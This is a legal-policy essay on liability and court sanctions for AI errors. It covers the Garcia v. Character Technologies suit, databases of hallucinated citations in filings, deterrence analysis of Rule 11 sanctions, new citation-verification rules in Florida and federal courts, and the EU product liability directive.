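Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters, before he killed himself in February 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the service, its founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology.

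In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. She held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Conway also declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

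Her distinction between design and ideas leaves out many of the errors that professionals make with AI. A federal appeals court drew a similar line in a 1991 case about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's false statement that a mushroom is safe might count as an idea. Victims would have a better case if they could show that the company had designed the chatbot to sound certain or to stop giving warnings in long conversations.

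Product liability also generally covers only physical injury and damage to other property. A lawyer whose research tool invents a case loses only money, so she would need a claim under her contract with the vendor or for misleading advertising. Restrepo and colleagues see a possible opening in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let product-liability and negligence claims over social media algorithms continue. But that case concerned a boy who died riding on top of a subway train, so it offers little help with financial loss.

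Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Newsroom America reports that dozens of other private lawsuits are pending against OpenAI, and that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. That verdict suggests that jurors will blame a product's design for psychological harm. As of late 2026, there still appears to be no US verdict on a product liability claim over a chatbot's answers.

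### Settlements and judgments

Most of these cases produced no decision on the law. The table below separates agreements from rulings and shows how much another court can learn from each.

| Case | How it ended | Value as precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Settlement; company denied a violation | None |
| Earnest | Settlement filed with a court | None |
| Two Sigma | Settlement; no admission | None for courts, though it shows how the SEC reads the duty |
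| *Moffatt* | Decision after considering the evidence | Persuasive only |
| *Garcia* | Early ruling, then settlement | Persuasive only; the judge assumed that the allegations were true |
| State and nonprofit suits | Pending | None yet |

Companies study settlements, and after the Pieces agreement law firms advised clients to check their accuracy claims. But settlement terms do not reliably show what the law requires, because a company may settle a weak case against it to avoid the cost and publicity of a fight. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, Judge Manasco had to explain why each written rule did not apply and what fault she had found, and other judges can test that reasoning. Regulators could provide some of the same benefit by publishing the evidence and legal argument behind each settlement.

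### How these powers compare with a court's inherent power

| Power | Does the decision-maker see the error? | Who is within reach? | How quickly can it act? | Can it compensate the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent power | Often, in the court's own files | Lawyers and parties | Weeks or months | Sometimes, for costs the misconduct caused |
| Consumer protection | Usually only after a complaint or investigation | Almost any business | Months or years, unless a judge grants a temporary order | Sometimes; penalties usually go to the government |
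| Fiduciary duty, enforced by the SEC | Through inspections, tips and firms' own reports | Investment advisers | Often years | Sometimes, through repayments to clients |
| Negligence | Only if a victim sues and can prove it | Anyone who owed the victim a duty | Often years; 15 months in *Moffatt* | Yes |
| Product liability | Only if a victim sues and obtains technical evidence | Manufacturers and sellers | Often years | Yes, mainly for physical injury |

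Judges can check a fabricated citation more easily than most AI errors, because it appears in a document filed with them and takes only minutes to look up. Judge Manasco punished the Butler Snow lawyers ten weeks after their opponents reported the false citations. In the Earnest case, rejected applicants could not see the model that had scored them, and a regulator had to investigate to find out whether similar applicants were treated differently. Since regulators already have wide authority over companies, a duty to keep records and report serious errors would help them more than a broader ban.

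Attorneys general can act against the companies that develop AI products, which is their main advantage over courts using inherent power. ChatGPT's developer was not a party in *Johnson v. Dunn*, so Judge Manasco could do nothing about the product that had generated the fake cases. An attorney general can require changes to software that thousands of lawyers, doctors or borrowers rely on. A mistaken order would also affect all of them, so there is good reason to require evidence and a hearing before making it permanent.

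Negligence and product liability are the best of these powers for compensating victims, but small losses seldom justify a lawsuit. Moffatt could pursue C$812 because British Columbia has a cheap online tribunal where people can usually represent themselves. Someone elsewhere who loses the same amount through a chatbot's error may have a good claim but no affordable way to bring it. A class action can combine many small claims, but chatbots give different answers to different people, so each customer may have to prove what the chatbot said and that it was reasonable to believe it.

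## Whether sanctions have reduced fabricated citations

Courts have punished fabricated citations more often than any other AI error by professionals, so these cases are the best available test of whether punishment changes behaviour. Judges have fined lawyers for them since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, yet the number of recorded cases keeps rising, and several judges have concluded that the sanctions are not working. The data don't show whether those judges are right, because nobody knows how many people file AI-assisted papers without checking them.

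### The Charlotin database

Most figures on the problem come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. The court must have discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. Charlotin leaves out decisions where only an opponent alleged this, apart from a few that he includes as a judgment call. A case can be listed without any sanction, because a warning is enough.

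The database held 129 cases from 12 countries in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By mid-December it held 719, which Jukka Ruohonen analysed in Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). The total reached 1,545 in early June 2026, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Demir reports 2,203 cases in October, 1,264 of them from 2026.

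Lawyers account for well under half of these cases. In April 2026 the database listed 803 self-represented litigants, 509 lawyers and 16 judges among 1,345 cases, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The three groups need to be considered separately because courts cannot punish them in the same way, and 16 judges are too few to show a trend.

Among US lawyers alone, the rise is just as steep. In February 2026 Elrod cited 239 cases from the database and wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better." Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October and found 587 US cases involving lawyers, although it may not have counted them the same way. Of these, 4 were from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. The monthly average rose from about 17 in 2025 to about 39 in 2026. Cases are dated by decision, which can come months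 after the filing, so some of the 2026 cases involve papers filed in 2025.

### How consistent the sanctions are

Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, examined 50 federal decisions from June 2023 to November 2025 on whether lawyers should face Rule 11 sanctions for AI fabrications. Judges imposed sanctions under Rule 11 in 43 of them and under another source of authority in two, including *Johnson v. Dunn*. They imposed no sanction in the other five.

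Courts declined to punish in five of Rodriguez's 50 cases, but the true rate is higher because he left out cases in which the judge only gave a warning. He also left out self-represented litigants and pending cases. In all 50 the court raised the issue itself, so his list doesn't cover lawyers who withdrew a fake citation during the 21-day safe harbour after an opponent complained.

Of the 43 cases with Rule 11 sanctions, 31 included a monetary penalty. The penalties ranged from $250 to $7,500, with a median of $2,000, and several lawyers sometimes shared one. Ten cases included an order to pay the other side's fees or costs, which could be much more expensive. The largest was $85,567.75 in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, where a lawyer had misused AI in four related lawsuits. Judges also ordered training, struck briefs, removed lawyers from cases and referred them for discipline.

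Rodriguez concludes that the courts' approach is inconsistent. Five of his cases make a useful comparison, because in each one the lawyer cited exactly three non-existent cases:

| Case | Where | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Cohen* | New York | None |
| *Hall v. Academy Charter School* | New York | None |
| *Cojom v. Roblen* | Connecticut | $500 |
| *Nora v. M & A Transport* | Louisiana | $1,000, training and referral for discipline |
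| *Oneto v. Watson* | California | $1,000, training, and notices to the client and the state bar |

The legal test explains part of the difference. In *Cohen*, David Schwartz was representing Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, and filed three fabricated citations that Cohen had sent him. Schwartz assumed that another of Cohen's lawyers had found them. The judge found "extreme carelessness" but not bad faith, which the Second Circuit requires for sanctions when a judge raises Rule 11 without a motion. Rodriguez found that most federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Louisiana, ask only whether the lawyer acted unreasonably. The same filing can therefore lead to a fine in Louisiana and no sanction in New York.

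But Connecticut is also in the Second Circuit, so the legal test does not explain why the lawyer in *Cojom* paid $500 and Schwartz paid nothing. Judges also differ. In April 2025 Lee Dunst, a New York magistrate judge, observed that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. He then fined a lawyer $1,000 for citing five non-existent cases.

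Some of this variation is deserved, because lawyers with the same number of fake citations can behave very differently afterwards. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Nearly every serious error led to a serious consequence. Lawyers who promptly admitted the problem fared much better, while those who gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated the misconduct fared worse. Candour may not fully explain the difference, since lawyers who made smaller errors may also find it easier to confess.

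If, as Feldman's finding suggests, a quick apology usually leads to a light sanction, the penalties may do more to discourage lawyers from lying about fake citations than to encourage them to check for fakes before filing.

### Heavier penalties

Many judges now share Judge Manasco's view that modest fines do not deter, and some penalties have grown much larger. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, two lawyers had to pay a $15,500 penalty plus the other side's fees, for a total of $110,204.38, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions*. The court also dismissed their client's claims. After the fake cases were discovered, they were removed from the filing, but the statements of law they supposedly supported stayed in, which the court called a cover-up.

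In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. In September a Massachusetts federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October a New York federal judge, who had already ended a case as a sanction, ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed his use of AI. Another court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

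Such penalties are still unusual. Vaquill counted 587 US lawyer cases, of which 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000 for fines and fee awards combined. Only 69 record $5,000 or more, and 116 record a professional sanction. Some entries are incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher. Ruohonen found a similar pattern in an earlier search of the database's descriptions of 719 cases worldwide. About 28% mentioned a warning and 19% a fine, and most of the 51 US fines he examined were below $5,000.

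Case-ending orders also raise a fairness problem, because the client loses the lawsuit over the lawyer's error. They might deter lawyers strongly, since a client who loses a good claim this way can sue for malpractice. But they are too rare and too recent to have had a measurable effect.

### Why a rising count does not prove that sanctions fail

The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

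recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a fake citation × share that a court catches and the database records

The number of recorded cases can rise even if sanctions make lawyers more careful. Suppose that in one year lawyers make 100,000 filings with AI, 1% contain a fake citation, and one in ten of those reaches the database, producing 100 recorded cases. Two years later, lawyers make 400,000 such filings. Sanctions have halved the share containing a fake citation to 0.5%, but courts and opponents now look harder, so one in five of those reaches the database, producing 400 recorded cases.

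These figures are invented, but AI use and detection have both grown. A 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites found that 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work for at least one purpose. Courts increasingly expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not done so, according to ABA Journal. Charlotin has built an automated citation checker, and he invites readers to send him cases missing from his database. More people probably sent him cases as the database became better known.

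The problem could also be getting worse without the count showing it. Elrod observed that AI errors now often appear as false quotations or false statements about real cases, which are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. Even judges miss invented cases. In the divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on two non-existent decisions. The error came to light only on appeal, and the appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500. If nobody had appealed, the case would probably never have reached the database.

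The rise among self-represented litigants, who accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US cases in October 2026, is even weaker evidence about sanctions. Liu and colleagues point out that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Litigants who don't know this won't have heard of the fines either.

Repeat offenders provide more direct evidence, because a lawyer who files fake citations after a sanction was not deterred by it. AI Lawyer Tools Compared's *AI Lawyer Hallucinations* reports that a federal judge sanctioned a New Jersey lawyer for the second time for the same conduct. But a few such cases do not show how often sanctioned lawyers reoffend. If only 5 out of 300 did, sanctions might be deterring the lawyers who receive them, even if they did little to deter others. To measure the rate, researchers would have to track every sanctioned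 lawyer's later filings.

### When checking is worth the time

Deterrence theory, as Rodriguez applies it to Rule 11, assumes that people compare the benefit of breaking a rule with the likely cost. What matters is how certain, how severe and how quick the punishment is. For a lawyer who cares only about money, leaving citations unchecked is cheaper when:

time saved > chance of a fake × chance of a penalty if there is one × cost of the penalty

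Suppose Leah uses AI to draft a brief. Checking the citations would take two hours, which she could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, so she saves $600 by not checking. There is a 20% chance that the brief contains a fake citation. If it does, there is a 30% chance that someone notices and the court makes her pay $3,000. Her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.3 × $3,000, or $180, which is less than the $600 she saves on these figures. The table shows what happens when the figures change.

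| Situation | Time saved | Chance of a fake | Chance of a penalty | Cost of the penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600 | 20% | 30% | $3,000 | $180 | Not checking |
| Fine doubles | $600 | 20% | 30% | $6,000 | $360 | Not checking |
| Detection doubles | $600 | 20% | 60% | $3,000 | $360 | Not checking |
| Leah also loses clients | $600 | 20% | 30% | $30,000 | $1,800 | Checking |
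| Software cuts checking to 20 minutes | $100 | 20% | 30% | $3,000 | $180 | Checking |
| Leah loses clients, but the AI is more accurate | $600 | 2% | 30% | $30,000 | $180 | Not checking |

With the other figures unchanged, the penalty would have to exceed $10,000 before checking was worthwhile. This supports Manasco's decision to make the Butler Snow lawyers send her order to their clients, since lost business can cost far more than a fine. But a faster way to check citations also makes checking more worthwhile, without punishing anyone.

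The last row shows that the same penalty gives Leah less reason to check as AI becomes more accurate, because each brief is less likely to contain a fake. There would be fewer fakes overall, but judges and opponents might also become less alert to those that remain.

Many lawyers also underestimate the chance that an AI's citation is fabricated. A lawyer who is sure the AI is right won't check, however large the penalty. Matthew Reeves, who was confident of his legal point in *Johnson*, may have made this mistake. Lawyers like him may need a reminder at the moment of filing more than the threat of a larger fine. The calculation also leaves out professional pride and concern for the client, which lead many lawyers to check even when the risk of a penalty alone wouldn't justify the time.

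Checking citations takes longer for self-represented litigants who have no legal database. Free access to court decisions, with a simple lookup tool, might therefore reduce their errors more than heavier sanctions would.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Better records of sanctions would help answer some of these questions. Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report AI-related sanctions to the federal judiciary's administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* suggests using such data to study whether larger penalties deter and whether cases cluster in certain courts. Official reports would be more complete than a database that one person maintains. But they would cover only the errors that courts catch and punish, so they could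 not show how often lawyers file fabricated citations.

To measure that, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. Software could do the first pass, but people would have to confirm the results because Liu and colleagues' best checker raised so many false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% in the share of filings with a fake citation, researchers would need about 4,700 filings from each period.

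Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random. Some judges regularly impose heavy sanctions for fabricated citations, and others usually give warnings. Researchers could therefore test the effect of severity by comparing how often lawyers caught before each type of judge do so again in later cases. This would measure the effect on the punished lawyers, but not on others who read about the sanctions.

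Florida's 2026 rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist is another test. In August 2026 a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over filings with at least 46 hallucinations, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. One case is little evidence of the rule's effect, and comparing the number of sanctions before and after the rule would be misleading, because judges may look harder for fakes once a rule forbids them. A sound study would sample filings by filing date and analyse self-represented litigants separately.

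A study of the Florida rule's effect would also need a comparison group, because better AI could reduce errors everywhere. If the share of lawyers' filings with a fake citation fell from 1% to 0.6% in Florida's state courts, and from 1% to 0.8% in a similar state without such a rule, the best estimate of the rule's effect would be a fall of 0.2 percentage points, half of the total change in Florida. A comparison with federal courts in Florida could mislead, even though the state rule doesn't bind them, because many of the same lawyers work in both. If the rule taught those lawyers to check everything, errors would fall in the federal courts too, and the rule would appear to have had no effect.

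## Writing a specific rule or relying on a general power

Florida's judges decided that fabricated citations needed their own rule. Other courts have concluded that their existing rules and powers were enough. Two federal appeals courts considered similar rules, and one dropped its draft while the other adopted a rule.

### The rule the Fifth Circuit dropped

After *Mata v. Avianca*, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, drafted a rule on AI. It would have required anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. The court received 13 public comments from judges, professors and practising lawyers. Elrod recounts that many commenters called the rule unnecessary because Rule 11 and Appellate Rule 46 already required lawyers to give courts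 accurate information. The court agreed, dropped the draft and posted a notice on its website reminding lawyers to check their filings.

The critics were right that the court could already punish a lawyer for fake citations, as it later did in *Fletcher*. But Rule 11 was a poor example, because it does not apply to appeals. The Fifth Circuit's draft also did not require a lawyer to check anything before certifying that nobody had used AI. William Cranford, who signed the motions in *Johnson v. Dunn*, did not know that Matthew Reeves had used ChatGPT, so he could honestly have signed such a certificate.

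The website notice did not solve the problem. Elrod lists eleven decisions that trial courts in the circuit issued on lawyers' AI fabrications between November 2024 and February 2026. Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, had also been warned personally. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly in another case but did not fine her. She swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce professional standards, but about three months later she filed the brief with 16 fabricated quotations. A certificate might not have stopped her, since she gave misleading answers even when the court questioned her directly.

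The decision also did not keep AI rules out of the circuit. The federal trial court for northern Texas has a local rule that requires a brief to disclose any use of generative AI on its first page, according to Yeary (2026). The judge can then ask which parts the AI prepared. A judge can use the disclosure to decide where to look for errors, but a lawyer can disclose the use of AI without checking any of the cited cases.

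### Florida's clause on citations

Several local courts in Florida had issued orders requiring people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida thought these orders were reasonable but made duties differ from court to court, so in *In re* (2026) it replaced them with one clause in Rule 2.515. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida state court represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." If that is untrue, a judge can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. Local courts may no longer add their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy.

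The clause does not mention AI, so nobody has to decide whether a search engine's summary or a word processor's suggestion counts as AI. It applies equally to a case invented by a chatbot, a client or a careless assistant. It also adds no paperwork, because the signer makes the promise by signing.

The clause is stricter than Rule 11 about fault. The signer promises "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief" that there are good grounds for the document, but the promise about citations has no such qualification. A lawyer who checked every case in a database that contained an error would still have made a false representation, although the judge could choose not to punish her.

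This strictness is easier to defend for the word "exist" than for "accurately cited". A case either exists or does not, but "accurately cited" might mean the right page number, the right quotation or a fair account of the decision, and lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a court decided. Florida's judges will have to settle the meaning case by case, so even this specific rule is partly a standard.

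The clause does not cover a citation that a lawyer makes only in oral argument, or facts that an AI system invented. The court did not change judges' existing authority to impose sanctions, so judges can still sanction errors outside the clause.

### The Tenth Circuit changes course

In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, ordered a Maryland lawyer, Amarsingh, to pay Frontier Airlines $1,000 towards the cost of answering fake citations from ChatGPT. According to the Denver Gazette, the judges appreciated her honesty but called her failure to check the citations reckless. They also sent their order to Maryland's lawyer regulators. The court could already punish this kind of carelessness.

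The court already had the power to punish people after they filed, but it wrote a rule to change what they do beforehand. Its clerk, Christopher Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents from people who had not, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

The Tenth Circuit posted its final rule on 20 November 2026. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that, from the start of 2027, lawyers and self-represented litigants who use AI must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation. If they violate the rule, the court can strike the document, refuse to consider the affected issue or decide the whole appeal against them. It can also impose fines and legal fees. The first three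 remedies fall mainly on the client, who may not have known how the lawyer prepared the brief.

If fabrications in the Tenth Circuit fall in 2027, the rule may not be the reason. Henderson also reports that Damien Charlotin has found fewer cases worldwide this year, which Charlotin attributes to greater awareness and better models. By October, his database had more decisions from 2026 than from all earlier years combined, so he may have been describing a recent change.

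Connecticut's state judges adopted a broader duty in June 2026. Lawyers and self-represented litigants there must independently verify AI-generated evidence as well as citations, and a violation can end their case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. By contrast, a federal judge in Alexandria, Virginia, said the same month that her court planned no AI orders, but that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions.

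### A federal version of Florida's clause

The day after Florida's court acted, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, asked the committee that drafts the federal civil rules to consider a similar change. In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026) wanted to prevent more standing orders from judges who "discern a gap in Rule 11". Under her proposal, anyone presenting a paper to a federal court would certify that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited."

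Barksdale's wording is almost the same as Florida's, but the duty is less strict because she placed her clause under the opening words of Rule 11(b), which require only a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who had checked carefully would not violate the clause if a citation still turned out to be false.

Her clause would settle a disagreement over whether Rule 11 covers invented quotations that support valid arguments. In *Fivehouse*, Judge Numbers thought the rule was a poor fit because the government lawyer's underlying arguments were valid. The new clause would cover any invented quotation because it is not accurately cited.

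The clause would not have applied in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Both of Butler Snow's motions concerned discovery, and Rule 11(d) exempts discovery motions from all of Rule 11, including any clause added to it. Judge Manasco would still have had to rely on the court's inherent power.

The amendment could even weaken the case for using inherent power. Manasco concluded that the drafters had probably left discovery motions uncovered by accident. If a committee revised Rule 11 because of fake citations, knew about *Johnson* and still left Rule 11(d) alone, a lawyer could argue that the gap was now deliberate. Justice Kennedy's dissent in *Chambers* would support an objection to using inherent power to get around a written rule's limits.

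An extra sentence in Rule 11(d) could make the citation duty and its sanctions apply to discovery motions. But in the Eleventh Circuit, a judge who acted without a motion from the other side would still have to find conduct akin to contempt. Another option is to add these motions to Rule 26(g), which already covers signed discovery requests and responses. Rule 26(g) has no 21-day safe harbour, and it allows a judge to award legal fees without a motion. But it allows sanctions only against the signer and the party the signer represents, so it would not reach Reeves, who added the fake cases but did not sign.

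*NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (Wang, 2025) requires every filing in Judge Wang's Colorado courtroom to include a certificate about AI, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. This order would have covered both men. The table treats each requirement as if it had applied in Manasco's court.

| Requirement | Covers a discovery motion? | Reaches Cranford, who signed? | Reaches Reeves, who added the citations? |
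|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit's draft | Yes | Only because his certificate was wrong | Unclear |
| Florida's clause | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |
| Barksdale's clause | No | No | No |
| Judge Wang's order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wang's order adds work for lawyers by requiring a certificate even when nobody used AI. If a court received 20,000 filings a year and each certificate took three minutes, lawyers would spend 1,000 hours a year on them. Individual orders also vary, so a lawyer who works in several courts must look up each judge's requirements. But Federal Rule 83 generally forbids a judge to penalise someone for breaching such an order if they had no actual notice of it.

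### Gunder's doubts and Rodriguez's amendments

In *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024), which Rodriguez discusses, the law professor Jessica Gunder criticised the discovery exclusion a year before *Johnson*, along with the safe harbour and the other procedural obstacles to sanctions. She predicted that courts would not punish fictitious AI output unless the offender knew it was false or was deliberately indifferent to obvious facts.

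Her prediction about courts was too pessimistic. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in most of the decisions Rodriguez collected, often for carelessness. But *Johnson* confirmed her concern about discovery, and cases that were resolved during Rule 11's safe harbour would not appear in his list.

Rodriguez thinks Rule 11 can work and proposes four changes. The rules committee would explain what a reasonable inquiry means when a lawyer uses AI. At a minimum, the lawyer would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and review any AI-written argument for logic and merit. The lawyer could not delegate these tasks to software or another person.

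The ban on delegation would have made it clear to Cranford that he could not rely on Reeves. Taken literally, it would also require a senior partner to repeat the work of a careful assistant who had already looked up all 80 cases in a brief. A duty to make sure a named person had checked each case would prevent most of the same errors with less work.

Rodriguez's next change would apply the same test of whether the lawyer acted reasonably to proceedings that the judge starts. The Second Circuit currently requires bad faith in those proceedings. Judge Underhill, who dissented from that court's decision, read the 1993 committee's phrase "akin to a contempt of court" as a prediction about when judges would act rather than a limit on their power. His reading fits Rule 11 better, since the rule's text sets no separate test for these proceedings. Under Rodriguez's change, Michael Cohen's lawyer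 could have faced a sanction for the three fake cases he filed in good faith.

Rodriguez would also remove AI fabrications from the safe harbour. He imagines a lawyer, Hillary, who discovers that her opponent, Hal, has cited fake cases. If Hal withdraws them within the 21-day safe harbour, Hillary recovers nothing, and Hal may do the same in his next brief. Rodriguez argues that this waiting period also conflicts with a lawyer's professional duty to report serious misconduct.

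Rodriguez overstates that conflict. Rule 11 stops Hillary from filing a motion for sanctions during the 21 days, but as he acknowledges, it does not forbid her to mention the fake cases in her own brief. Johnson's lawyers reported Butler Snow's citations to the court within days. The loss of compensation is the more serious problem. A narrower change could let Hal avoid a penalty by withdrawing the paper quickly, but make him pay for the time Hillary had already spent looking for the cases.

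Rodriguez's fourth proposed change would let judges award legal fees when they start sanctions proceedings themselves. Some judges already do this, although Rule 11 does not allow it. In a 2005 survey that he cites, 55% of federal trial judges thought the rule should compensate as well as deter. The change would give awards like the one in *Rivera* a firmer legal basis.

None of the four changes would extend Rule 11 to discovery motions. But if Rule 11(d) had also been amended to cover those motions, two of the changes would have allowed Manasco to sanction ordinary carelessness in *Johnson* and compensate Johnson's lawyers.

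### How long a federal rule takes

The civil rules committee scheduled a meeting for 21 October 2026, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Advisory Committee on Civil Rules meeting*. The U.S. Courts website lists Barksdale's suggestion and an agenda for that month, but there appears to be no public report of a decision on the suggestion.

Any change to Rule 11 would take years. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published in August, would change four civil rules, but not Rule 11. The public can comment on the package until February 2027. It then needs approval from two committees, as well as the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. The changes could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. If the committee published a change to Rule 11 in August 2027 and followed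 the same timetable, the new rule would take effect in December 2029, more than four years after *Johnson*.

Some proposals in the August package have taken even longer. They would make it easier for self-represented litigants to file documents electronically, and they respond partly to suggestions from 2020. The slow process gives judges, lawyers and the public time to find mistakes. Florida's clause took effect just 18 days after the court's decision, but the court invited comments only after adopting it.

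### The stalled rules on AI evidence

A separate committee has struggled with evidence produced by machines. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But the rule may not apply if a party offers an AI system's estimate of a car's speed from a video without an expert to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same tests to the machine's output.

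The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, and on 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance it, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026). The committee also declined to publish proposed Rule 901(c), on deepfakes. Under that rule, a party challenging an item as a deepfake would have to produce some evidence that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than the usual one.

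Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reports that the committee had surveyed nearly 1,000 judges about AI and decided to hold a symposium before going further. Baker Botts note that fifteen judges in a survey before the committee had encountered deepfake issues, while a majority favoured a rule. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the symposium was due in October 2026, to consider whether either rule was necessary and how to write one that would remain workable as technology changed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials have been moving closer to shelving the project because of the burden on lawyers, the slow process and the difficulty of defining AI.

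Waiting is easier to justify for deepfakes than for fake citations. Few judges have encountered deepfakes, and courts can already exclude evidence that nobody has shown to be genuine. The gap that Rule 707 would close is more troubling, because a party can avoid a reliability test by offering machine-generated evidence without an expert witness.

### A European rule made in advance

The European Union's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so judges do not have to extend an older rule to cover it. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

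The directive also helps victims who would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complex system. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose technical evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If proof would still be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. When judging whether a product is defective, the court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Andreas Matthias imagined an adaptive lift whose maker could not predict its behaviour. Under the directive, that unpredictability would not automatically excuse the maker if the lift injured someone.

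But the directive does not compensate purely financial loss, and Matthias's executive lost only money when she missed her meeting. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses it only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the victim uses the data for any professional purpose. It would not compensate a traveller misled about an airfare, a loan applicant given a false reason or a business whose database an AI agent deleted. Its preamble also says that information is not a product, so courts may still have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a software defect or false information.

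A companion proposal, the AI liability directive that the European Commission put forward in 2022, could have helped with some of those financial losses by making fault-based claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. These provisions would have covered any kind of loss that national law compensates. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still governs these cases.

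Legislators added software to an existing rule but could not agree on a separate law for AI. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but Florida's clause also adds a few words to an established duty.

### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow's analysis helps explain why fabricated citations are a good subject for a specific rule. Since a rule costs more to write than a standard but less to use, writing one is worthwhile when:

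extra cost of writing the rule < number of uses × saving per use

Suppose lawyers, judges and officials spend $1.5 million worth of time on a rule about fabricated citations, and the rule saves $3,000 per case because nobody has to argue about which power applies or how much fault it requires. The rule would pay for itself after 500 cases, and Charlotin's database had 1,492 from the United States by October 2026. With the same figures, a rule for a problem that arises ten times a year would take 50 years to pay for itself.

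Kaplow also considers the people who use a rule to decide how to behave, most of whom never appear in a sanctions case. A clear citation rule could save a little time for every lawyer who wonders what checking the court expects. This strengthens the case for a rule, unless the rule requires a certificate that takes longer to complete than resolving the uncertainty would have.

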